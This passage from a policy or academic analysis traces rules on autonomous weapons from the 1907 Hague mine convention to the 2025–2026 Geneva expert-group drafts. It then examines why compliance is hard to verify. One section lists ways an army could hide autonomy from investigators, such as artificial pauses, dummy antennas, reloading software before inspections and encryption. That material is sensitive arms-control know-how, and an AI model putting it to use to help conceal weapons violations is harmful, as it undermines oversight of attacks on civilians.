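| End of the war | Each state does its utmost to remove its mines | No standard for "utmost" |

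France and Germany refused to accept the article on commercial shipping. Britain signed, but declared that it could still contest the legality of an act that the convention did not prohibit, a position close to the thinking behind the Martens Clause. Britain had also wanted to restrict mining on the high seas, but no article did so.

Like the weapons declarations, the convention had a general participation clause. It was to run for seven years from January 1910 and then continue unless states denounced it. The parties also promised to reopen the subject six months before the seven years ended, but that date fell in July 1916, when most of them were at war, and they never reopened it. The convention is therefore still in force.

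The 1907 convention on mines did not formally bind the countries at war in 1914, because Russia had never signed it. Germany used mines from the start. On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain entered the war, the German steamer *Königin Luise* laid a field off the Suffolk coast, and the British cruiser *Amphion* struck one of the mines the next morning and sank. Dunley finds that the Germans paid little attention to the effect on neutrals and civilians. Britain dropped its own objections almost as quickly, and within weeks its Cabinet was discussing mines aimed specifically at neutral ships. In 1918 Britain and the United States, where the public had been most outraged by mines in 1907, laid about 70,000 of them between Orkney and Norway, the largest minefield of the war.

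Dunley argues that navies' expectations of their enemies mattered more than the weakness of the 1907 text. He is probably right about the rules on coasts and trade, which would have taken away much of what made mines useful, but his argument fits the rules on mines that drift or break loose less well. A loose mine is of no use to the navy that laid it and may sink one of its own ships, so a navy gives up little by making such mines safe. The duty to protect and warn peaceful shipping also outlived the war. In 1986 the International Court of Justice relied on the principles behind Convention VIII when it held that the United States had breached humanitarian law by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning ships.

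### Defining a capability

The delegates of 1907 did not have to argue about what a contact mine was, but autonomy is harder to define because armies can add it to ordinary weapons. In Geneva, as Bruun recounts, India has argued that states need an agreed definition first, since otherwise they cannot know what they are regulating. Pakistan and Palestine disagree. They regard autonomy as a capability that can be added to existing weapons and that relies on technologies that are still changing.

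Bruun answers India by arguing that many bans do not describe a class of weapon. She identifies four bases for the prohibitions in modern treaties. The last column of the table below shows how each could apply to autonomous weapons.

| Basis of the prohibition | Example from an existing treaty | Applied to autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Physical description | Mines that detectors cannot find | Difficult, because the same aircraft may fly with or without an operator |
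| Function | Mines that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off | A ban on weapons that react to people |
| Effect | Lasers that cause permanent blindness | Little help, because the explosion is the same whoever chose the target |
| Use | Dropping incendiary weapons on concentrations of civilians | A ban on launching such weapons into towns |

Bruun considers function the most promising basis for a rule. States could prohibit autonomous functions that leave the user without the necessary control over targeting decisions. She notes that this would perhaps be the first time that arms control regulated a decision-making process instead of a technology. Negotiators would not have to define the weapon, but they would still have to agree on how much control is necessary, and the United States and Russia both oppose an international standard for that.

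For one kind of weapon, the ICRC avoids the need for a theory of control by borrowing from the law on mines. Its proposed ban covers autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It also covers any weapon whose target profile, the stored description that the weapon compares with its sensor data, represents people. The ban would apply to an aircraft whose target profile is a human shape, but not to one whose target profile is a tank, even though the tank has a crew.

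Unlike Bruun, the expert group spent a great deal of effort on a definition. According to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair rewrote the definition during the September 2025 session, and delegates were discussing new wording from the ICRC the next day. The list of documents kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows another set of changes from the chair on 31 August 2026. Three days later he asked delegates not to comment on the paragraph because he was still thinking about it.

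The resulting definition is based on capability and covers the automatic guns that warships have carried since the 1980s to shoot down missiles. This does little harm when the rules attached to the definition mostly repeat duties that armies already have. If states used the same definition in a ban on possession, navies would have to give up those guns or negotiate an exemption. The draft left room for an exemption by mentioning the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" at a later stage.

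### What the draft prohibits and what it restricts

The version of the two-tier approach that the GGE on LAWS reached on 18 December 2025 sets out both tiers in detail. Its upper tier has three prohibitions on use:

- No one may use an autonomous weapon that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, that is inherently indiscriminate, or that cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason.
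- No one may use an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.
- No one may direct an autonomous weapon at civilians or civilian objects.

Two of these add nothing, because the same prohibitions already apply to artillery and rifles. The one on effects is more useful. In Bruun's terms it is a ban on a use, and it depends on the circumstances, so a weapon that is lawful in the open sea may be unlawful in a harbour. It also makes the commander's foresight the test, so a weapon that performs well on average would still be unlawful on a given day if the person launching it could not tell what it was likely to hit. The ICRC wanted states to keep this wording because it turns the general ban on indiscriminate attacks into a rule a commander can apply.

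All other autonomous weapons fall into the lower tier. An army may use them under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the draft spells out in five measures:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human being assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
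- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning while it operates.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in good time, or it can destroy or disarm itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The requirement that a weapon can be switched off, or can disarm itself, descends from the 1907 rules on drifting mines. Those rules set a limit of one hour, but the expert group's draft contains no figures, even for how large an area may be or how many targets a weapon may strike on its own. Its five measures are also only recommendations, since under the draft states "should" ensure human judgement and control by these means among others. Even if governments turned the draft into a treaty word for word, an army that ignored one of the measures could argue that it had achieved the same control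 in another way.

Other provisions apply before and after an attack. States should review a new weapon's legality, and review it again if a modification significantly affects how it finds and engages targets. They should test it in realistic simulations, train its operators, and reduce automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's answer too readily. After an attack, states must be able to investigate incidents internally. The mine convention had hardly anything comparable, apart from the promise to convert old mines.

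### Where the wording became weaker

Newspapers have mostly covered the final night in September 2026, when American and Russian diplomats cut the text, but some important provisions had already been removed by then.

The draft report that the chair circulated in July no longer contained the limit to military objects. The ICRC, which had read that limit as allowing autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, asked states to restore it. The July draft was stronger in another respect, because it added requirements that the functions that find and engage targets be adequately predictable and reliable, and that the weapon's operation be traceable and explainable.

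The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, made further cuts on 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, records him explaining that he had deleted the paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and stockpiling unlawful weapons. He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might water down states' existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deletion removed the draft's only limit on holding weapons, and with it the main difference between the draft and the Hague pattern.

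The chair also changed the December wording, which required states to ensure that commanders and operators understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair thought that real understanding was difficult to ensure, so the new wording required only that people *can* understand the weapon. A state might meet this requirement even if an officer had never read the manual, provided the manual was clear.

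Switzerland called what remained the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned that further deletions could cause the whole package to fail. Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea were broadly content with it. On the last day, Reuters reported that American and Russian opposition had put the outcome in doubt (Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The chair suspended the public meeting, stopped the clock so that the session would still officially end on 4 September, and moved the delegates to another room.

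NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian news site, summarises the *Washington Post*'s account of that closed session, which came from three people familiar with the talks. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and changed the text so fast over roughly 15 hours that smaller delegations could not keep up. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the adopted version lost, and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria complained of last-minute changes by "a few delegations" but did not name them.

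| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording | Who changed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Military objects only | No such limit | Gone by the chair's July draft |
| Making and stockpiling unlawful weapons | States refrain | No rule | The chair, 3 September |
| Understanding the weapon | Commanders and operators understand it | They can understand it | The chair, 3 September |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Required in the July draft | No mention | Closed session, with the US and Russia pressing |
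| Ethical considerations | Due regard | No mention | The same |
| Design and development | Covered, as well as use | No mention | The same |
| Applicable law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only | The same |

The last row matters outside war. The ICRC worries that police forces will acquire autonomous weapons that target people. Police work comes under human rights law, which permits force only when absolutely necessary. In den Bosch later described the adopted wording as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is arguably a little wider than humanitarian law but still does not cover policing outside war.

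NV also reports that the two delegations removed a requirement for humans to verify targets that AI had identified. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, because a weapon whose targets a person checks before each strike is not autonomous under the group's definition. The December draft had no such requirement, but it did require a human to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets. The sources may have meant that provision. Human Rights Watch does not mention such a cut.

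The American delegate had given the reasons the day before, saying that the main work left was to state legal principles accurately and to make clear which parts of the text were not law. This is a serious point, because "predictable" and "explainable" are not terms of humanitarian law. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations had raised this objection. A list that mixes these terms with legal duties might suggest that any weapon without these qualities is unlawful. Supporters of a treaty would reply that the talks are of little use if states may only write down what already binds them.

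The American objection is also odd given American policy. According to a Xinhua report, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), the Pentagon's 2023 directive has several provisions similar to the deleted ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, but the government had not published the new version by late September. The delegation may have been avoiding an international commitment to standards that the Pentagon was about to change.

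Much of the lower tier seems to have survived. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements among the losses. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, in den Bosch told governments that the report still specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Human Rights Watch considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

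Governments have already begun to interpret what is left narrowly. Turkey insisted that the report creates no new obligations, and on the last day it denied that the report requires constant, direct human control in every phase of an attack, according to the United Nations transcript. It said that a weapon may still make its own decisions about navigation and self-protection within parameters that a human has authorised. It also used the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" applies only to judgement. Docherty had asked states on behalf of Human Rights Watch to apply the word to both.

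The two-tier structure is no longer certain. Løvold reports that at about 2 a.m. on the last night of the November conference, the proposed mandate still referred to an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. the phrase had been removed, after Russia reportedly objected to it. The expert group's new mandate does not mention the two-tier structure, which delegates had worked on for three years.

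### A radar-hunting munition under both rules

Suppose an artillery officer wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars but does not know where they are. She marks out a ten-by-fifteen-kilometre area on a map and launches one loitering munition into it. The munition circles for up to two hours, searching for the radio emissions of a military radar, and dives on the first one it detects, without anyone approving the dive.

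This is an autonomous weapon under the expert group's definition, because the officer chose only the category of target.

A rule modelled on Convention VIII would treat the munition much like a drifting mine, since it moves about and fires without a human decision. It would have to become harmless within an hour after the officer loses control of it. The drafters would need to define control, and the natural choice is a working radio link through which she can call off the attack. A two-hour flight would be lawful if the link stayed intact. If she launched the munition without a link, it would have to disarm itself within an hour, and a second hour of armed flight would be unlawful. If the enemy jammed the link twenty minutes into the flight, the munition would have to be harmless by the eightieth minute.

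The other articles carry over fairly well. A munition that strays out of its area would have to disarm at once, like a mine that has broken its cable. One that dives and misses would have to become harmless, as a torpedo must. The officer's army would have to take every possible precaution to protect civilians and warn them about the area, but could delay the warning until after the attack if it needed surprise. It would also have to help clear unexploded munitions after the war.

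A mine-style rule would not limit what a weapon may attack. A contact mine cannot tell a warship from a trawler, so the delegates of 1907 protected shipping mainly by limiting how long a stray mine stayed dangerous. A munition that struck an airport's weather radar in its fortieth minute would comply with such a rule, although the attack would probably violate the ordinary duty of distinction.

The Geneva text does not prohibit the munition as a class, because an army can clearly use it lawfully against some radars in some places. The officer's difficulty is the prohibition on effects that she cannot anticipate and limit. An air-defence radar often sits on a truck, which may move during the two hours, so she has to consider every place in the area where it could stop. In empty desert, she can expect to kill the crew and damage the vehicle wherever it stops. In a city, the truck might park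 in a square, beside a block of flats or outside a hospital, and the expected harm to civilians ranges from almost none to dozens of dead. Unless she can rule out the worst of these places, she cannot say in advance that the attack is proportionate.

Under the lower tier, the commander can bring the attack within the law by limiting it to a district where she knows the streets, shortening the flight, or keeping a link to the munition and watching its camera. Her choice of target helps, since a military radar is military by nature and would satisfy even the ICRC's stricter wording. Her army should have tested whether the sensor confuses military emissions with those of civilian radars. One munition can make at most one strike, but if she launched forty, she would need to show that she could foresee their combined effects.

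Whether two hours is short enough depends on how long her information about the area stays accurate. It might stay accurate all day in the desert, but it may be out of date in ten minutes in a town that people are fleeing.

| Two-hour attack on radars | Mine-style rule | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, working link | Lawful | Lawful |
| Desert, no link | Unlawful after the first hour | Probably lawful, if the munition disarms itself at the end |
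| City, working link | Lawful, with precautions | Doubtful unless someone is watching and can call it off |
| City, no link | Unlawful after the first hour | Probably unlawful from the start |

The two rules differ most in two cases, the desert without a link and the first hour above the city, and in both the Geneva text gives the more sensible result. Time without control is a reasonable measure of danger for a drifting mine, which may meet more ships the longer it floats, but a poor one on land, where the danger depends mostly on who lives in the area.

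Under the mine-style rule, two opposing armies would have to accept the same answer, at least if they agreed about when the link failed. Under the Geneva text, however, two conscientious officers could look at the same map of a city and disagree about whether the effects were foreseeable. A careless army could claim the same kind of honest disagreement, which would make it harder to show that it broke the rule.

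Negotiators can combine the two methods, as the amended mines protocol of 1996 does with its general duties to protect civilians and its exact figures. Anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft must be built so that no more than one in ten fails to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. A protocol on autonomous weapons could similarly keep the test of foreseeable effects and add fixed limits where the danger is greatest. It could require every munition to disarm when it leaves its assigned area, which would restrict armies as little as the rule on loose mines restricted navies. It could also set a maximum flight time without a link over places where civilians live.

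American officials could still object that any figure would be wrong for some weapons, but the objection is weaker against a limit for one setting than against a single standard of human control for all weapons. Diplomats would need to define that setting. They could borrow the definition of a "concentration of civilians" from the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons. The definition includes the inhabited parts of cities, refugee camps and columns of refugees.

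## Why compliance is harder to see in an autonomous weapon

Even if negotiators write a clear rule, other states need to find out whether an army follows it. Inspectors can check a limit on holdings in peacetime by learning what weapons a state owns and what they can do. Checking a rule on use means establishing, after an attack, what an army did with a particular weapon. The Hague declarations on weapons needed only this second check, which outsiders could often make without an inspector. Autonomy makes both checks difficult, because an army can change a weapon's software in minutes and because the damage is the same whether a machine or a person chose the target.

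### Breaches that left a trace

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) lists several bans that states regularly respect even though they have no compliance measures, including the bans on expanding bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. All three concern injuries, so a surgeon can find evidence of a breach without anyone inspecting an arsenal. The use of gas was just as easy to notice. A drifting mine that was still live hours after breaking its cable showed that somebody had laid a mine that did not meet the 1907 convention's standard, though it did not always show who.

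Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to control weapons from antiquity onwards and found that formal verification is not essential. But states need some way to see whether a rival is complying, because restraint in war rests mostly on the fear of retaliation.

Bruun points out that autonomous weapons have no characteristic effect that the law treats as unlawful. Suppose a small attack drone has a camera, a radio, a warhead and a computer that recognises vehicles. In its confirm mode, the computer draws a box around a vehicle on the screen of an operator several kilometres away, and the drone dives only if the operator presses a key. In its automatic mode, the computer picks the vehicle that best matches its stored description and the drone dives at once. In both modes the computer steers the dive, since the radio link often fails close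 to the ground. Whether or not the operator pressed a key, a witness sees the same dive and an investigator finds the same crater and fragments.

### Inspecting a stock of two-mode drones

Suppose a treaty lets armies keep this drone but forbids them to load the automatic mode. An army owns 10,000 of the drones and has secretly loaded the forbidden software on 5% of them. Inspectors choose 50 at random and read the software on each. The chance that any one drone is clean is 0.95, so the chance that all 50 are clean is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The inspectors therefore have about a 92% chance of finding at least one violation while examining only one drone in 200. If the army had cheated on only 1% of the drones, that chance would fall to about 39%, and the inspectors would need to examine roughly 300 drones to raise it to 95%.

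These are good odds for finding chemical shells, because a shell that inspectors examine on Monday will hold the same chemical on Friday, but they mean very little for software. With a day's notice, the army can reload the permitted version on its 500 illegal drones, and the inspectors will find nothing. If the inspectors arrive unannounced and every drone has the permitted version, the army can load the automatic mode on all 10,000 after they leave, so the 92% applies only while the inspectors are there.

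Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) concludes that confirming in advance that a drone could not attack autonomously is "virtually impossible", and that armed forces would consider an inspection of their software much too intrusive anyway. Scharre and Lamberth note that a state can send out a software update much faster than it can build more missiles or enrichment plants. An inspection could still catch a careless army, and finding forbidden software would be real evidence of a violation, but finding none would not prove compliance, since an update could add it later.

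The calculation also assumes that the automatic mode is a separate program. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely. In that case every drone carries the same code, and inspectors would find the capability in the first one they opened. But they still would not know whether soldiers ever switch it on, so under a rule on use they would have no violation to report.

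### What inspectors would have to read

Inspectors of nuclear weapons can rely on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they told missile types apart by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts uranium, which needs much more enrichment for a bomb than for a power station, with an AI data centre, where no physical trace separates permitted computations from forbidden ones.

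The recognition model in a drone's computer is a large file of numbers, and nobody can tell what it will do just by reading them. The step that waits for the operator's key press is ordinary code and easier to understand, but it may be a few lines among many thousands.

Civilian products use the same parts. A farm drone that counts cattle also needs a camera, a small computer and a recognition model, and Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Monitoring the large data centres that train the most capable AI models would not help much either, because recognising a tank is a narrow task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers limits on advanced models built for military purposes and cautions that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

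By 2024, armed drones had also spread to about 40 countries, according to Altmann, and about 30 of these were making or developing their own. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones. Inspectors need a random sample not much larger for a large stock than for a small one, but they can draw it only if they have a complete list of the drones. Such a list is feasible for warships but much less so for a product that a small workshop can assemble from parts bought online.

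A weapon's behaviour can also depend on conditions that inspectors do not see. Suppose the two-mode drone asks for confirmation as long as its radio works, but attacks by itself after ten seconds without a signal. On a test range with clear reception, inspectors would see a weapon under human control. At a front where the enemy jams every frequency, the same software would make it an autonomous weapon. Conditions can also affect recognition, so a model that can tell a tank from a tractor in July may fail in snow. Under the Geneva draft, it matters whether the user can anticipate a weapon's effects, but no demonstration can cover all the conditions of a war.

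### Approval on paper

Confirm mode does not guarantee that a person makes the decision. Gubrud and Altmann examined how the Pentagon's 2012 directive defined a human operator's "selection" of a target and could not tell what the operator had to do. She might have to place a cursor on the target, or only say "Go" if the screen showed a single group of targets. If she controlled the weapon through a brain–computer interface, a conscious decision might be enough.

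If one operator supervises twenty of the drones and approves each target in two seconds, the log will contain twenty genuine approvals. It will not show whether she had any reason to approve, because all she saw was a box the software had drawn. An army could remove the automatic mode from every drone, pass every inspection, and still have its operators accept whatever the computer proposes.

Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to hold fire unless they have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's recognition of targets. Read literally, this would rule out attacking solely because the machine had drawn a box around a target on the screen. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since an investigator would have to reconstruct what the commander knew at the time.

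### Signs that outsiders can observe

Some signs of autonomy are visible, and Kallenborn thinks investigators should look for them on the battlefield instead of in factories. The table lists the signs that he, Altmann and Gubrud have proposed and the other explanations an accused army could offer for them.

| Sign | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The wreck has no means of receiving commands | Nobody could have approved the strike after launch | A missile may fly to fixed coordinates without choosing anything |
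| The wreck contains a specialised AI chip | The weapon may have been able to choose targets | Piloted drones use such chips for steering and image processing |
| The weapon reacts faster than a person could | Software made the decision | A person may have approved the target earlier |
| More drones adapt to events than operators could plausibly control | Software coordinated them | Drones on pre-programmed routes can look coordinated, though they do not adapt |
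| A state runs large trials | It is developing autonomous weapons | It may be testing navigation or piloted drones |

A missing data link is the strongest of these signs because it is physical, so a later software update cannot change it. Investigators would need to check for a cable as well as an antenna, since some drones in Ukraine receive their pilot's commands through a long optical fibre. Kallenborn says that finding an AI chip is inconclusive, but that the absence of one is strong evidence against autonomy.

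An army that knows what investigators look for can hide most of these signs. Programmers can add a pause of a few seconds before each attack to imitate human speed. Altmann regards faster reaction as probably the strongest military reason for wanting autonomy, so the pause gives up part of that advantage, but the army can still attack through jamming. Antennas are cheap, and an army could fit one to every drone whether or not it used them.

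Large trials may also be a weaker sign than they once seemed. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need so much development and testing that a state would struggle to conceal it. They meant important military systems, such as swarms that attack an enemy's major weapons, and the argument may still hold for those. A small drone that searches for one kind of object needs less preparation, and an army already at war can test it in combat.

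None of these signs can show that a person was in control. An army that investigators falsely accuse has no obvious way to clear itself, so honest states, too, have a reason to want better records.

### Libya and Zaporizhzhia

A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Ismael Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industries, denied that the Kargu-2 had been used this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can carry the technology. If the drone could operate either autonomously or under human control, its presence on the battlefield doesn't show which mode was used. Three years later, Altmann wrote only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" there.

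The evidence from Ukraine is much better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew at a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three people. Ukrainian investigators found no antenna and no link to an operator in the wreck, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), which summarizes *New York Times* reporting. They did find an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that hobbyists can buy for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resale markets offer it, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the software was unencrypted and that investigators could still read the object-recognition code. Staples writes that the drone's developers had trained it to identify propane tanks, which it missed.

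Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency story, adds that the investigators examined wrecks from several attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting. By Kallenborn's reasoning, the computer is the weakest evidence, because a piloted drone could carry the same one. The missing antenna and the readable code are far more persuasive. The findings come from one side in the war, but outside experts could examine the computer and its code for themselves.

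The investigators were also lucky. The drone came down in a city that Ukraine controlled, its computer survived, and its software was not encrypted. Kallenborn warns that advanced military drones may destroy themselves or protect their data. Russia could encrypt the software and add an antenna to the next batch at little cost, which would leave investigators with much less evidence.

Even this evidence could not establish everything that a rule on autonomy might require. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone to a specific location before its own targeting took over. Under the Geneva chair's exception for specific targets selected by personnel, Russia could argue that its operators had chosen the tanks at that gas station and that the software only found them. If the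 operators had chosen only the neighbourhood, the drone would clearly meet the definition. The orders the operators received would show which they had chosen, but the wreckage does not.

Whether a person or the software chose the tanks matters only for rules about who makes that choice. If the gas station was a civilian object, the attack was unlawful either way. Investigators can often judge this kind of breach from the place, the target and the damage.

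### Inspections that states would refuse

A state could demand closer inspection, including full access to the software, but other states seldom agree to this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating alone should not prevent an agreement if both sides would be better off without an arms race and inspectors could catch cheating. In its account, states resist inspections because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Officers who visit a base to look for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

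They express this in a model of two states, one that might arm secretly and one that watches it. A deal can deter secret arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring reveals it. The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds and everyone learns of the new weapons, or because monitors notice it before it succeeds. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the cheater can lose up to that much. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ, which is below one, discounts the future.

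Closer inspection raises τ and makes cheating less attractive. But it also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war, and beyond some point that state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough inspection to deter cheating. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond compliance, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

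Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, and Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period covered battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured anyone, which contributed to the war of 2003. The theory does not explain every failure, since most of the objections at The Hague in 1899 had little to do with inspection. But Schwarzhoff's remark there that a state could hardly show its new rifle to its rivals is an early statement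 of the same problem.

Autonomous software makes both sides of the problem worse, because loading it costs almost nothing and almost always works. The model also assumes that successful arming becomes known at once, which is reasonable for a battleship but not for a software update to drones an army already owns. If success stays secret, the bracket shrinks to τ, and deterrence depends entirely on monitoring.

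Anyone who can read a drone's recognition software can learn what it looks for and probably how to fool it, with decoys, paint or netting. The code in the Zaporizhzhia wreck helped to show that the drone chose its own target, but the Ukrainians also learned from it that they needed to protect their propane tanks. A state that opened its software to inspectors would give its enemies the same help, unless someone found a way to prove what a program does without disclosing it.

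Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to whole technologies. They ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. They also ask how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would see. They applied these two tests to 24 technologies. They expect agreements to fail in a "dead zone" where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widely used.

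Five technologies fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953, and drones since 2006. Only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification procedures. Drones were easier to control before 2006, while military models were still distinct from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be in the dead zone too, because any sign of its purpose would be hidden in the code.

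Five cases are a small sample, and space technology is the most informative of them. American and Soviet negotiators tried repeatedly to ban anti-satellite weapons, and in the late 1970s the Soviets asked to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Motor vehicles are much less informative, because there is no sign that states ever wanted to limit them.

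Inspectors of autonomous weapons would face a harder task than telling military from civilian use. They would have to distinguish between two military uses of the same drone, which comes from the same factory, travels in the same crate and serves in the same unit in either case. Vaynman and Volpe list fast conversion from civilian to military use among the factors that make deception easy, and switching this drone between modes takes no longer than changing a setting.

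For technologies in the dead zone, they advise states to manage behaviour instead of capabilities, and they accept that others could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. This is close to the Hague pattern, but it works only for behaviour that others can observe. A radar track can show that a munition circled over a town for three hours, and a crater can show what it hit. Outsiders could use such evidence to check limits on flight time, area and type of target at least some of the time, but not to tell whether anyone pressed the key.

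## Ways of checking compliance and what each can show

States have often made arms agreements without any means of checking compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. The table adds a treaty that seems to fit each level.

| Level | What it involves | A treaty that seems to fit |
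|---|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can confirm what states report | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 |
| Consultation | Parties can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| No oversight | The agreement provides nothing | Declaration on expanding bullets, 1899 |

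Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight, a larger share than at any other level. There were 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and only two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The essay came out of a two-day research event, and some of its classifications look generous. Under New START, for example, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases, so the checking was mutual rather than independent. But the drop after the 1990s is too steep to depend on a few such cases. Wan and colleagues call the absence of oversight a political choice. That choice was sometimes reasonable, as with expanding bullets, whose wounds can be evidence of their use. A treaty on autonomous weapons could not rely on wounds and would need other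 methods. Some of the methods researchers have suggested are already in use, and others are only proposals.

### Declarations and legal reviews

The simplest method is for states to tell one another what weapons they have. Governments supply photographs of each type of major weapon under the Vienna Document, which Altmann described as still valid in 2024. For battle tanks, they also give the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. The now-defunct treaty on conventional forces in Europe provided for the same exchange. Altmann suggests a similar one for remotely controlled weapons that would also include their size. Sir Edward Fry made a similar offer for warships in 1907.

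Governments could also exchange their legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 requires its parties to carry out these reviews, but not to share the results. Suppose an army announces that its reviewers approved the automatic mode of the two-mode drone only against vehicles, in open country and by daylight. If one of these drones later strikes a car in a town at night, critics can quote the army's own conditions. Such an announcement would support a rule on use, but a complete list of drone types and numbers would do more to support a limit on holdings.

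An enemy would learn from the same announcement to move at night and hide in towns, so most governments would probably publish something vague. Nobody can tell whether a declaration is true just by reading it. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose that each state pass laws that punish violations and make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting them, so that a government that lied would need everyone who knew to keep quiet.

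### Limits on what outsiders can see

Negotiators can avoid the need to inspect software by limiting something visible and hard to change, such as size, payload or range. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. Scharre and Lamberth apply the same reasoning to swarms of small drones that attack people. States that fear such swarms could ban all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones.

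Altmann would prefer a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles because it would be easier to verify. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and attachment points under the wings, and observers could watch manoeuvres. He concedes that it is too late for such a ban, because too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

A limit on physical features can support only a limit on the weapons an army holds. Inspectors would learn how many armed drones an army had and where it kept them, but nothing about how the drones recognise targets, so armies would have less to fear than if they had to open their software to inspection. But they would have to give up piloted weapons they now rely on. The method works better for large aircraft than small ones, since a soldier can fix a grenade to a shop-bought quadcopter in minutes.

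A treaty could require only that every armed drone have a working receiver or a control cable. An inspector could check this in a depot, or an investigator in a wreck. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had neither, so it would have broken the rule whatever its software did. But a receiver shows only that a person could have intervened.

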